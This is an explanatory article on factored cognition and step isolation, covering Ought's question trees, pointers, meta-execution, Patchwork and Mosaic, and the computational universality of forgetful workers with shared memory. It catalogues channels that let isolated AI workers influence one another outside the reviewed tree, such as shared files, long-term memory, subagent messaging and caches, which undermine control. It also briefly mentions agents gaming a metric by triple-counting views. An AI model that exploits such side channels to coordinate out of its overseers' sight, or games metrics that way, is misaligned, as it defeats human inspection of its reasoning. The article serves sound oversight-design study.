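# Shared memory and persistent state between isolated AI reasoning steps

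## Isolated reasoning steps and the channels between them

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by combining many small, separate pieces of thinking. Someone splits the question into smaller ones and gives each to another person or AI model, who may split it again. They pass their answers back up until whoever has the original question can answer it. The non-profit Ought, which had made the idea its main project by 2018, hoped to use it to build safer AI, because people can inspect a machine's reasoning if it works in small explicit steps. That hope depends partly on keeping the pieces separate. Designers keep adding notes, files, long-term memories and caches of saved results because they are useful, but these all let one piece of thinking affect another outside the exchange of questions and answers.

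Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person could look up facts and do sums, but could not learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy can delegate in the same way, which adds up to 10,000 more copies at the next level. Ought treated what this group could and could not work out as an open research question. It also said that factored cognition is not by itself an approach to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), since someone would still have to train a system on it.

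### A contract and fifteen workers

Suppose the question is whether a small company can safely sign a long contract with a supplier. The first worker splits it into two questions, what the company must do and what happens if something goes wrong, and passes each to another worker. Those two workers split their questions again, so that four workers deal with payments, other duties, liability and termination. A last split gives eight workers narrow questions, such as whether the price can rise or whether the contract renews automatically. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 workers. The last eight read the contract's clauses, while the other seven mostly read answers from the workers below them.

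A worker here means one call to a person or a model. It sees a limited amount of text, acts and ends. When one worker asks a question and another answers it, the first is the parent and the second is its child. Workers linked this way form a question tree, and a worker together with all the workers below it forms a subtree.

A worker that is a language model sees only its context window, which is the text it can take into account in one call, including its instructions, the question, any documents and whatever it has written so far. Beyond that, it has only what it learned in training. A session is one run of an agent (a model that works in steps with tools such as a file editor), from an empty context until that context is full or someone closes the session. According to the AI company Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, its hosted agents start each session with a fresh context by default,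 and any state they built up is gone when the session ends.

People are harder to reset, because a lawyer who answers two questions about the same contract remembers the first while answering the second. Ought proposed showing each workspace (the question, notes and results in front of a worker) to a different person for a short time, such as 15 minutes. No one then builds up an understanding of the case that others can't inspect.

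### Why isolation might help

The safety argument is roughly that a step which takes in one clause and returns one sentence is small enough for someone to check. A worker that sees only the notice period also has little material for a harmful plan, because it has no information about what the other fourteen workers are doing. Its output reaches the rest of the tree through its parent, which can discount, rephrase or drop it.

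Ought reasoned that any bad outcome could only come about through a sequence of steps that people endorsed, but called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, only a better starting point. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought's overview of designs for trees of workers, acknowledges that every worker may act sensibly on what it sees while the overall result is wrong, because nobody has the big picture. Suppose one clause in the contract lets the price rise every year and another renews the deal for three years unless the company objects twelve months ahead. Either might be tolerable alone, but together they could lock the company into three more years of rising prices. The workers who read them sit in different halves of the tree, so only the worker at the top can put the two together, and it has only summaries to go on.

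In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into steps about as small as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, completing all 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves without an error. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each move was a separate subtask for a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which received only the information needed for that move. MAKER called the model several times independently for each move and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes.

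Meyerson and colleagues suggest that if important real problems can be split up this way, strict limits on what each model sees and affects could make auditing and control easier, and independent agents would find it harder to collude. They did not test this. The experiment measured correctness on a puzzle whose strategy was fixed in advance, and it gave the models no reason or opportunity to cause harm. It shows that models can complete a very long task while each seeing very little of it, if someone has found a way to divide it. The researchers leave open which important problems can be divided this way.

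The voting does illustrate one concrete use of isolation. If a call is right with probability p, and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million, but the formula assumes that voters err independently. Meyerson and colleagues had some evidence for this assumption. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both. If voters could read each other's notes, one persuasive mistake could mislead enough of them to win the vote.

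### A test for isolation

The safety argument relies on step isolation, which means that one worker's output can affect another's only through the questions and answers passed along the tree. Separate context windows are not enough to ensure this. Isolation fails if changing what one worker writes, whether in its answer, its notes or a file, could change another worker's output other than through those questions and answers.

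The test allows the worker who checks price rises to influence the worker who checks renewal through the workers between them in the tree. If the first had reported steeper rises, the top worker might have asked the other half of the tree a sharper question, and the renewal worker might have answered differently. That influence would have gone up three levels and down three, and five workers along the way could have stopped it. But if the price worker writes "supplier is reliable, no need to read the small print" in a shared file and the renewal worker opens the file, isolation has failed because no parent handled that line.

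The test concerns what *could* happen, so steps that share a file fail it even in a run where none of them opens the file. It depends on whether the probabilities of the outputs shift. A different output on one rerun proves nothing, because language models choose their words partly at random.

A related property in computer security is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. As Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. A question tree needs something more permissive, since siblings may influence each other through their parent. Rushby calls this channel control. His example is an encryption controller, in which information may pass from the plaintext side to the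 network side only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for message headers. The parent in a question tree corresponds to the encryption unit.

Rushby also notes that specifying what the components in the middle must do is a separate problem. The same is true of specifying what a parent must do. A child that sends its parent a misleading answer still passes the isolation test. Isolation restricts only the route that influence can take, so someone still has to read the messages sent along it.

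The restriction is still large. Fifteen workers make 105 pairs, and the tree directly joins only 14 of them, while a single file that everyone can read and write joins all 105. In a clean tree, as Ought points out, the instruction is simple: return whatever is most helpful to the worker that asked. The intended behaviour becomes less clear once a worker can change things far away in the tree without going through its parent. For example, with a shared file, it is less clear whether the price worker should serve the payments worker or everyone who might open the file.

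### The channels

Ought gives a good reason to open such routes in its example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets there has solved dozens of easier problems and learned concepts along the way. A fresh worker with 15 minutes has none of this background, and Ought did not quite know how to replace it. A store, meaning any place outside a worker's own context where someone can leave information for later, is a tempting substitute.

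| Channel | Plain example in the contract case |
|---|---|
| Scratchpad: a worker's notes on its own question | The termination worker runs out of time, and another person continues from the half-finished notes |
| Shared workspace: a page that several workers can see and change | One worker edits the common glossary entry for "delivery date", and four others rely on it |
| Long-term memory: notes that outlast the task | A note from last year, "this supplier's terms are fine", turns up in front of a new worker |
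| File system: the files on the machine where the workers run | A worker saves its own tidied copy over the original contract |
| Cache: saved results that spare the system from repeating work | One worker's reading of "material breach" comes back when a second worker needs the same thing |
| The outside world: anything that workers can both act on and observe | One worker emails the supplier, who then changes the online price list that another worker is checking |

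The scratchpad is the mildest case. It doesn't connect workers if only one of them writes and reads it, but it becomes a channel when several people take turns on one question. Ought considered this arrangement as a way to let workers wait for answers without gaining extra thinking time. It fails a strict reading of the test, because the first person's notes affect the second person's output. However, the failure is confined to one point in the tree, and it disappears if the successive people are treated as a single worker.

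File systems cause more trouble in practice because they are easy to overlook. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an agent can delegate side tasks to subagents. Anthropic lists "context isolation" among their benefits, meaning that intermediate steps stay inside the subagent and only its final message returns to the parent. This resembles a question tree, except that a subagent starts in the same working directory as the main conversation unless the user sets an option that gives it a separate copy of the project, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Two subagents with write access can therefore affect each other through the files they edit, even when their contexts are completely separate.

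Workers can also communicate outside the tree by messaging each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which teammates write directly to each other and can share a task list. When the feature is on, a subagent that the main agent names starts as a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one. Named subagents can message each other even without a team. Anyone relying on the tree shape for safety would want to know which of these arrangements is in use.

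Isolated workers can still affect one another through the outside world, and no software setting fully closes that channel. Ought thought it acceptable to let workers query Google or Wikipedia when the information changes slowly compared with the task, since the source then behaves like a fixed reference book. In a conversation with a user, however, each message changes the situation for whoever speaks next. Ought concluded that workers could not all talk to the user directly, because their interactions would interfere with one another.

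### Four questions about any store

The useful facts about any store are who writes to it, who reads it, whether anyone can overwrite an entry, and how long entries last.

The first two decide whether a channel between workers exists. All fifteen workers can read the contract without breaking isolation if only the company's lawyer can change it, because nothing one worker does then alters what another reads. A log that every worker writes to, but that only an auditor opens after the run, doesn't break isolation either. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives an example of splitting access this way, with a store for the whole organisation that agents can only read and a store for each user that they can also write to. By default, however, Anthropic attaches a store with write access.

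If workers can overwrite shared state, a later reader may see something different from what an earlier one saw. Ought sketched a workspace with named slots, where a new result replaces the old one and the next worker sees only the current revision. If a worker's edit to a glossary entry turns out to be wrong, someone tracing the error needs to know which workers read the old entry and which read the new one, but they can't learn this from a store that keeps no history.

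The longer an entry lasts, the more later work a mistake in it can affect. If a worker wrongly writes "The supplier always accepts a liability cap" in a scratchpad that is discarded after its reply, the harm is limited. In long-term memory, the same line may affect next year's contract, when nobody remembers where it came from. Claude Code can give a subagent a long-term memory directory. At the start of each run, it adds the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the directory's main file, whichever comes first, to the subagent's instructions, so the subagent receives any old note in that portion without searching for it.

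The answers differ a good deal between actual designs:

| Store | Who writes | Who reads | Can entries be overwritten? | How long do they last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace notes in Ought's basic designs | The worker on that question | That worker, or a successor on the same question | Depends on the variant | Until the worker replies |
| Anthropic's memory store | Sessions with write access, and developers | Every session it is attached to, and developers | Yes, but the old version is kept for a time | Beyond the session |
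| Claude Code subagent's memory directory | Runs of that subagent | Later runs of that subagent | Yes | Across conversations |
| Claude Code team's task list | The lead and teammates that have the task tools | The same agents | Yes, as tasks change state | Beyond the session, under a retention setting |

Designers can restrict a store one property at a time, for instance by making it read-only or by allowing additions but no edits. They also need to ask how long the store keeps its change history, separately from how long it keeps the entries. Each change to an entry in Anthropic's memory store creates an immutable version, but Anthropic warns that it may delete past versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a live entry. An entry that agents revise often can therefore keep influencing sessions after part of its revision history is gone.

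## Pointers and workspaces in Ought's prototypes

The fifteen workers could divide the contract among themselves because each clause was short enough for one of them to read. A list of a million items is too long for any worker in the tree. Reading it at one item per second would take more than eleven days, and a worker has 15 minutes. Splitting the list doesn't help by itself, because a worker has to receive the whole list before splitting it. Ought points out that workers who must spell out everything they pass to each other would fail at a task as simple as sorting that list.

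Pointers avoid this. A pointer is a short label for a piece of data, and a worker can pass it on without opening it. For example, a parent wants to know 300 × 5,019 and marks each number as a separate item. The child sees only "What is #1 * #2?" It can open #2 and find 5,019. It can also ask its own child whether #1 equals 1, without learning what #1 is.

Ought then applies the idea to a novel. A worker must summarise the book behind #1. Opening #1 shows it the first sentence, "Who is John Galt?", and a pointer #2 to the rest of the book. Opening #2 shows the second sentence and a pointer #3, and opening #3 shows the third sentence and a pointer #4. The example stops there, but the natural next step is for the worker to ask a child to summarise the text behind #4, then combine the child's summary with its own, so that no worker would ever hold the whole book.

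Reaching the last page of a chain like this is slow because a worker must open thousands of pointers. A tree in which each pointer leads to two more is faster. It can hold a million items in 20 levels (2^20 is slightly over a million), so a worker can reach any item by opening about 20 pointers.

In practice, the data behind the pointers sits in a common store that every worker adds to. Unlike the shared file in the contract example, this store can pass the isolation test if it meets two conditions. First, the data must be immutable, so that any change produces a new object with a new pointer and leaves the original intact. Second, a worker may open only pointers that it received in a question or an answer, or that lead to something it made itself. One worker then can't alter what another reads or leave a message for an unrelated worker to find. Letting workers browse the store would break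 the second condition, even if every entry were immutable.

### Meta-execution

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose ideas Ought's taxonomy mostly reviews, built a complete scheme called meta-execution out of pointers. He starts with an agent that competently pursues some values and wants to use copies of it to build a more powerful and more robust agent with the same values. The copies answer a question about the larger agent, roughly "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?", and never decide directly what it should do.

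Everything in the scheme is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. The first copy sees only that opening question. It can then do four things:

- look at a message by opening a pointer;
- spawn a new agent, which gives it a pointer to that agent;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply to whoever asked, which ends its work.

Suppose input #2 is a request to check a contract. The first copy opens #2 and reads "Is #3 safe to sign?" It spawns an agent and sends it the message "List the company's duties under #3." The agent replies "The duties are #4." The first copy then spawns another agent to ask whether anything in #4 is unusual, and continues this way until it can say what the larger agent should do, which it may manage without ever opening the contract.

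Its final reply is again a message that may consist largely of pointers, so the system has to turn it into an actual output. Christiano does this by asking more questions: what string the agent should output, what its first character is, what the code number of that character is, and whether that number is zero and, if not, whether it is even or odd. Eventually every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the system can ask again if it gets any other reply. The system also asks what state the agent should end up in, and keeps the reply as the #1 of the next round. The larger agent's only memory is therefore a message that its workers explicitly compose.

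The indirect opening question puzzled some readers. One of them, Donovan, asked what this layer added to what he guessed was the simpler version, a tree that starts with the question someone actually wants answered. He wondered whether pointers and delegation mainly provide capability while the extra layer mainly provides security. Ought gives a similar reason. If seeing some input would make a worker malfunction, the system can hide the input behind pointers and let workers analyse it piece by piece. In the illustration, even a single question is split into a list of words, and each word into a list of letters.

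A budget keeps the tree finite. Christiano gives the first agent a fixed number of operations, such as a billion. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation. The sender must also give the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. If an agent with 1,000 operations opens one pointer, sends one message and hands over 400, it has 598 left. If the recipient uses 150 and returns 250, the sender continues with 848. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, but it can ask for more in its reply.

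How the budget is divided affects isolation as well as the amount of computation. A single counter of remaining operations for the whole tree would be a store that every worker writes to, so a wasteful worker in the payments half could leave the renewal worker with no operations. If each parent divides its own budget among its children, that influence also has to go through the parents.

### Going back to an earlier worker

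In the designs described so far, a child answers once and disappears. Christiano also wanted workers to be able to return to someone they had consulted before, which is part of what he calls strong HCH. HCH ("humans consulting HCH") describes a person with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine, which produces an infinitely deep tree of questions. In the weak version, workers interact only through questions and answers. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) defines strong HCH as a variant in which workers can also communicate directly and read and write some shared external memory. According to Zhu, Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ.

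Zhu asks how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket, and thinks this would be hard with weak HCH. A shared memory could help because knowledge could build up in it while the individual workers act like ants in a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

Taken at face value, a memory that all workers can read and write gives up step isolation. Meta-execution, which builds on strong HCH, gives up much less of it because its agents are as immutable as messages. In Ought's example, a worker creates an agent and receives a pointer to it, @1. The worker asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets back the figure for American football, 4,351 square metres, and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after that exchange. The worker then asks @2, "What about a soccer field?" The agent at @2 can interpret this because it has seen the first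 question, and the worker receives an answer and a third pointer, @3. All three pointers stay valid, so the worker can return to @1 at any time and find an agent that has seen no questions.

Suppose the payments worker and the termination worker both hold a pointer to an agent that has read the whole contract. If that agent had a single running memory, the payments worker could tell it that the supplier is reliable, and this could influence its next answer to the termination worker. The agent would in effect pass information between the workers. With immutable agents, each question creates a new version of the agent, and the version that answers the termination worker has received nothing from the payments worker.

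Follow-up questions weaken the other part of the safety case, which depends on keeping steps small. If a parent sends fifty messages in a row, each to the latest version of the same agent, that agent builds up a history of fifty exchanges. It may end up doing most of the work itself, leaving little to divide among the rest of the tree.

Nobody can save a person's mental state at the pointer @1 and resume from it later, so Ought proposed treating the state of the workspace as the state of the worker. Different people answer different messages to the same pointer, each starting from the same page of text. Anything the first person understood but didn't write down is lost. The hope is that the page contains enough to put them all in roughly the same frame of mind.

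### The argument for immutability

Isolation is a welcome effect of immutability, but Christiano's own argument for immutability is that workers would otherwise need to be told when to change shared state. Ordinary programs change their own memory, and each has its own conventions for doing so. For example, a list must stay sorted, or a counter may only go up. In meta-execution, no programmer supplies these conventions for each new task, so the agent would need to have them from the start. Because the same agent has to handle every task and object it meets, it would need something like a universal rule for when to change shared state. Christiano found it "completely unclear" what that rule would be.

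He thinks answering questions needs no new rule, because people already have a workable, if implicit, idea of what makes an answer accurate and helpful. A worker that answers questions without altering anything doesn't need to know who else uses an object or what they use it for.

Suppose all the workers share one list of the contract's clauses, and a parent asks a child to sort them by the amount of money at stake. After the child rearranges the list, a worker in the other half of the tree that was told to check the twelfth clause opens a different one. Both workers did what they were asked, but the answer is wrong. With immutable data, the child would have returned a pointer to a new, sorted list, and the old pointer would still lead to the clauses in their original order.

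This also illustrates Ought's worry about edits that bypass the parent. The child could have spoiled the work on clause twelve even while helping its parent as much as possible.

Written rules, which people often use to manage shared data, are hard to apply here because no one in the tree can give the same rule to every worker who has a given list. A parent can tell its child to leave the list's order alone, but workers with other parents may have the same list. A very simple rule, such as "add, but never edit", might be general enough to build in from the start, though workers would still have to judge what is worth adding. Christiano said he saw no comparably simple approach, but he didn't prove that no such rule exists. He asked to hear from anyone who found a different approach as natural.

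"Helpful" also depends on hidden conventions. A child asked for the area of a football field has to guess that its parent wants square metres. But the parent sees the answer and can ask again if the guess was wrong.

The design documents make a good case that the mechanism is coherent. One can specify what a worker sees, what it may do, what its actions affect and, in a sentence, what its duty is. The documents can't establish that workers will do their duty, or that the outcome will be good if they do. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests increasing the number of views. Another group, competent but unaware of the purpose, does this by counting every view three times. Immutable data would not have prevented this, because no agent needs to edit anything. Zhu's list of the major open problems in Christiano's agenda includes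 whether a system can gain capability in this way without introducing alignment failures.

### Patchwork

Ought also implemented the mechanism in *Patchwork*, a command-line program for answering questions recursively. Ought meant it as a test bed for HCH and a model for a later web app. The user plays every worker in turn. Each time, the screen shows the question, a scratchpad, the sub-questions asked so far and a pointer to the workspace's predecessor. The answers to the sub-questions and the workspaces that produced them start out locked, so the user sees only a label for each.

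The user has four possible actions, which differ slightly from Christiano's. "Ask" creates a sub-question, "unlock" opens a pointer, "scratch" replaces the contents of the scratchpad and "reply" answers the question. When the user replaces the scratchpad, the program creates a new workspace that links back to the old one and leaves the old one unchanged, although the user sees what looks like an edit. A later worker sees the new note first and can still find the old one. All the data goes into one store, which keeps a single copy of anything that workers enter twice.

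Patchwork is also lazy, meaning that it waits for an answer only when someone wants to read it. A user can ask a first question, put its locked answer into a second question, put that locked answer into a third, and unlock only the third answer. This is efficient, and all influence still passes along the tree, but the parent forwards the first two answers unread, possibly before they exist. It therefore can't judge whether to discount, rephrase or drop them, which was part of the case for the tree. Ought noticed a harmless version of this problem, in which a child fails and the next worker receives the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" A misleading answer would be passed on in the same way, but without an error message to reveal the problem. A system built on pointers can therefore pass the isolation test even if its parents check very little.

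Someone inspecting the finished tree of workspaces can infer many of the workers' actions but, according to Ought, can't recover which pointers a worker unlocked. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the tree shows which workers had a pointer to it but not which of them read it.

Patchwork also assumes that the worker always takes the same action when it sees the same screen, which lets the program repeat stored actions instead of asking again. A person who remembers the previous screen doesn't fit this assumption well.

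Ought acknowledged that the program had bugs, that its handling of several users was "hacky", and that its abstractions were probably not powerful enough for a complete HCH system. The program had no budgets, so automated steps could in principle loop forever, and the developers added a separate check to stop them. Ought later replaced it with Affable, a prototype written in Haskell that keeps all its state in a database.

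### Mosaic

Patchwork tested whether the mechanism could run. Mosaic, a web app for recursive question-answering with pointers, was meant to test whether groups of people could use that mechanism. Ought's *Mosaic* describes the app as an alpha version with bugs, missing features and usability problems. The app automatically turned any text in square brackets into a pointer and showed participants one workspace at a time.

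Ought's *Foundations*, a progress report from the end of 2018, lists what the developers had added over six months. A scheduler made sure that no two people worked on the same workspace at once and that sub-questions came before their parent questions. Ought had first wanted human managers to do this, but this proved harder than expected. Each workspace had a time budget, and a user could pass on part of it with a sub-question, much as in Christiano's scheme. Mosaic could also limit the number of characters entering and leaving a workspace.

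Over two months Ought ran seven one-hour online experiments with Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and similar organisations. The experiments took about 50 person-hours in total, including discussion. In six of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The first six experiments had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

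The participants solved only a few of the questions. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours when they divided it up, but the sessions lasted only one hour. Ought concluded that the 90-second limit caused frantic behaviour, which may have made the problem harder than necessary, and came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but called the experiments exploratory and doubted that they had reached the hard core of the problem. That seems right, since a few solved questions in unfinished trees are little evidence for or against the method.

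Ought's experiments provide even less evidence about isolation, because the participants were not very isolated. In the second experiment, which Ought describes in most detail, they discussed strategy in a chat while they worked. Anyone who handled several workspaces in an hour could remember the earlier ones. The organisers wanted a mostly stable group that would build up expertise, and the participants collected strategies in a shared document over several sessions. All this was sensible for people learning a difficult new skill, but it also let information pass between workspaces outside the tree.

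Ought planned to address the lack of time with "oracles", users with unlimited budgets and full background information who would directly answer the sub-questions that would teach the researchers least. An oracle who answered questions in several parts of one tree would also bring knowledge of the whole task to every answer. Researchers can reasonably accept this when testing whether a certain split of a question works, but the same run couldn't show what workers achieve when each sees only a small piece.

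Neither program became a finished system. Ought still describes Mosaic as a prototype in its overview of the project, and the tools from 2022 listed there are for writing programs that combine calls to language models. Relay, a parallel project, had used a sequence of people passing on notes instead of a tree.

### Where state is allowed to change

The taxonomy allows for edits because an append-only workspace, where workers can add content but not change or delete it, also has drawbacks. It keeps growing, and workers can't improve their replies later.

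The smallest departure is a workspace with named slots, or registers. In Ought's example, a worker wants to find out how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. Register A holds the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and register B holds a list of five approaches. The worker tries all five and sends the results to register A, overwriting the dime's volume. A later worker who needs the volume has to ask for it again, and can't know that someone already did.

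This makes a series of people worse at imitating one person. Someone who works on a question for an hour remembers what used to be in register A, but the fourth person in a series may never have seen it. Ought suggested that this may not matter if designers stop trying to imitate one person and let each worker make just one change to the workspace they receive. The loss also affects only that question, since only the people working on it see the registers.

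In an ordinary tree, one worker's bad reply can spoil every answer above it, and nobody returns to fix it. Ought therefore considers persistent workspaces, where every workspace stays open after its first reply. For example, the first answer to "How many cars are there in the United States?" can be "I don't know". Workers then receive the workspace one after another, and each makes a small improvement or passes if they see none.

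If a worker changes a reply, the system updates the parent's workspace and marks it as stale, meaning that someone needs to review it. If a worker rewords a sub-question, the system does the same to the child's workspace. In the contract case, suppose the renewal worker's answer changes from "no automatic renewal" to "renews for three years". The termination workspace becomes stale, and the next worker to receive it may revise its answer. That revision makes the workspace above it stale, and further revisions can do the same up to the top. The worker on the top question may then reword the question to the other half of the tree, which makes the workspace for that question stale, and the updates can continue downwards. They stop wherever a worker decides that nothing needs to change.

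These edits are easier to reconcile with isolation than a file that everyone can write to, because an edit reaches other questions only as a changed question or answer, and a worker handles it at every step. Successive editors of a single workspace still affect each other. The tree can also be temporarily inconsistent, with the top answer still based on a reply that someone has since withdrawn.

Ought left several parts of this open. Any workspace could be the next to need a worker's action, whereas in a tree without edits only one is waiting at a time. An algorithm has to choose between them because each worker sees only one workspace. In theory it could cycle through all of them repeatedly, though the choice might greatly affect efficiency. Workers can also slightly influence each other, since an edit that sets off a long chain of revisions takes up time that might have gone to another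 workspace. It was also unclear how to divide budgets and whether repeated improvement makes the whole tree more reliable as the number of fallible workers grows.

The same marks could be used to handle new outside input. When a user sends another message, the system could mark as stale only the work that depended on the conversation so far and reuse the rest. This requires a record of which workers looked at what, and Patchwork's workspaces don't keep one.

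Patchwork has no edits of this kind. A user who realises that a question was badly worded can ask a better one and include a pointer to the old work, so that the new workers can reuse parts of it. Ought thought this would need more work to be as convenient as editing. The developers meant to reconsider allowing real edits if immutable data couldn't imitate them well.

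## Why workers with a shared memory can compute what one long-running agent can

Patchwork's developers left open how well immutable data could imitate real edits. The theory of computation partly answers that question. If time doesn't matter, a series of workers who each forget everything after one call can compute any function that a single long-running agent can. They need a shared memory that can grow without limit, but they never need to overwrite anything in it.

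### Finite automata and Turing machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Two states are enough to tell whether a row of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. But no finite automaton can check that the brackets match in texts of every length, because it would have to count the open brackets and would eventually run out of states.

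Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a language model is a finite automaton if it always gives the same output for the same input and can read only a limited amount of text, such as 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why. The vocabulary and the context window are both finite, so there are only finitely many possible contexts, and each can count as one state. Conversely, a model with room for two tokens can imitate any finite automaton if one token stands for the current state and the other for the next symbol.

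A Turing machine also has a finite table, but it adds a tape, an unlimited row of cells that each hold one symbol. At every step, the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and enters its next state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape, much as a computer runs the programs loaded onto it.

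An AI agent is a program with a large table of numbers. A universal machine could therefore run the agent, though extremely slowly, if the agent's random choices were supplied as part of the input. So if forgetful workers with a shared memory can act as a universal machine, they can compute anything the agent can.

### One step per call

Schuurmans showed this for a particular model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without retraining it. He chose a small universal machine called U15,2, which has 15 states, labelled A to O, and the two symbols 0 and 1. The shared memory is a dictionary that stores values under names. It has an entry for each cell of the tape, one for the position of the head and one for the next prompt. The system then repeats a short cycle:

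1. A small program fetches the next prompt from the memory and inserts the symbol from the current cell.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which sees nothing else.
3. The program finds the assignments in the model's reply and writes them to the memory, including the choice of the next prompt.

The cycle ends when the next instruction is "halt". Schuurmans restricted the small program to pattern matching that a finite automaton could do, so that the system's computational power couldn't come from that program.

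Suppose the machine is in state A, with its head at cell 42, which contains a 0. The rule for this case is to write 0, move right and enter state B. The prompt for state A gives this as the default result, and a different result if the current symbol is 1. The symbol is 0, so the model returns the default. The program then writes 0 in cell 42, changes the head's position to 43 and selects the prompt for state B.

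If the other cells also contain 0 at the start, the first four calls are as follows:

| Call | State | Cell | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| 3 | C | 44 | 0 | 0 | left | G |
| 4 | G | 43 | 1 | 1 | left | G |

The fourth worker reads the 1 that the second worker wrote. If the second had written 0, the fourth would have sent the machine to state H instead of keeping it in G. The third worker never saw that cell, so the second influences the fourth directly through the memory, and the computation depends on that influence.

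The proof that this works for runs of any length is by induction. At the start, the dictionary matches the Turing machine's tape, head position and state. If they match before a call and the model replies correctly, they also match after it. They therefore match after every call, provided the model replies correctly to every prompt it could receive. There are 15 × 2 = 30 combinations of state and symbol, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model set to choose its most likely output instead of sampling, and got the correct reply each time.

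The construction didn't work with every model Schuurmans tried. He also couldn't get reliable results from prompts with an "otherwise" branch, so he rewrote every rule as a single if-then. Fixed outputs matter too, because one wrong reply can make every later step wrong. If each call were right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 10,000 calls would have about a 37% chance of being error-free.

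### Text as the memory

The small program still does some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) treats this as a weakness and removes both the program and the dictionary. Its memory is one long string of text. At each step, the model reads the symbols at the start of the string and adds its output to the end, and its window moves forward by one symbol. This makes it a Lag system, a type of machine known to be universal since 1963. If the model only copies what it reads, the string cycles through the window, so the model eventually sees every part of the memory again.

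Simulating U15,2 in this way took 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues found one system prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. Some rules must add two symbols to the string instead of one, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system could compute no more than a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input.

Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided", but the string can be far longer than the model's window, so the system still needs a store outside the worker's context to hold the rest. That need explains why their result doesn't contradict *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), which proves that a fixed transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with finite precision can't imitate every Turing machine. It also proves that an agent can do so if it combines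 such transformers with a memory module and simple tools.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and got Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct to apply them all. They then repeated the test with untrained networks, whose weights were random. They trained only an encoder, which translates the symbols into inputs for the network, and a decoder, which translates its outputs back. Above a certain size, these networks passed too. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't add to the functions it can compute. Universality is therefore almost no evidence of a worker's judgement, since an untrained network can also be universal.

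### How much a finite store can hold

All these results need a memory without a fixed limit. *Neural Paging* (2026), which restates the universality result for agents with external memory, explicitly requires the memory to grow with the length of the input. Real stores are finite, and some of those used between workers are very small. Delethink, for example, clears a reasoning model's context at intervals and keeps only the question and a short carryover from the previous stretch of reasoning.

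Take a carryover of 4,096 tokens. If the vocabulary has at most 2^17 = 131,072 different tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each one. The carryover then holds at most

4,096 × 17 = 69,632 bits,

or about 8.7 kilobytes. Readable text holds much less, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. If nothing else passes between the workers, whatever they have learned must fit into those bits, however many of them there are and however long they work.

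For example, workers might read 70,000 clauses, note whether each one favours the supplier, and then answer questions without rereading the clauses. There are 2^70,000 possible patterns of yes and no, but only 2^69,632 possible carryovers. Some pairs of patterns must therefore lead to the same carryover, and the workers can't answer correctly for both, even with better prompts.

A long-running agent with only a 4,096-token window faces the same limit. The limit also means that a deterministic chain with no new input will eventually return to an earlier carryover and repeat itself forever. A laptop is technically a finite automaton too, but it has so many possible states that the limit rarely matters, whereas with 8.7 kilobytes it can matter quite soon.

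### Universality without overwriting

Schuurmans's dictionary is mutable because the program overwrites old values, but Ought had already remarked that a mechanism with immutable pointers is universal, whether workers ask sub-questions or follow one another. It gave two informal reasons. Workers could run programs in a language like Scheme without the features that change stored values. Alternatively, each worker could perform one step of a universal Turing machine and see only the current part of the tape, which would be stored as a list that can be followed in both directions.

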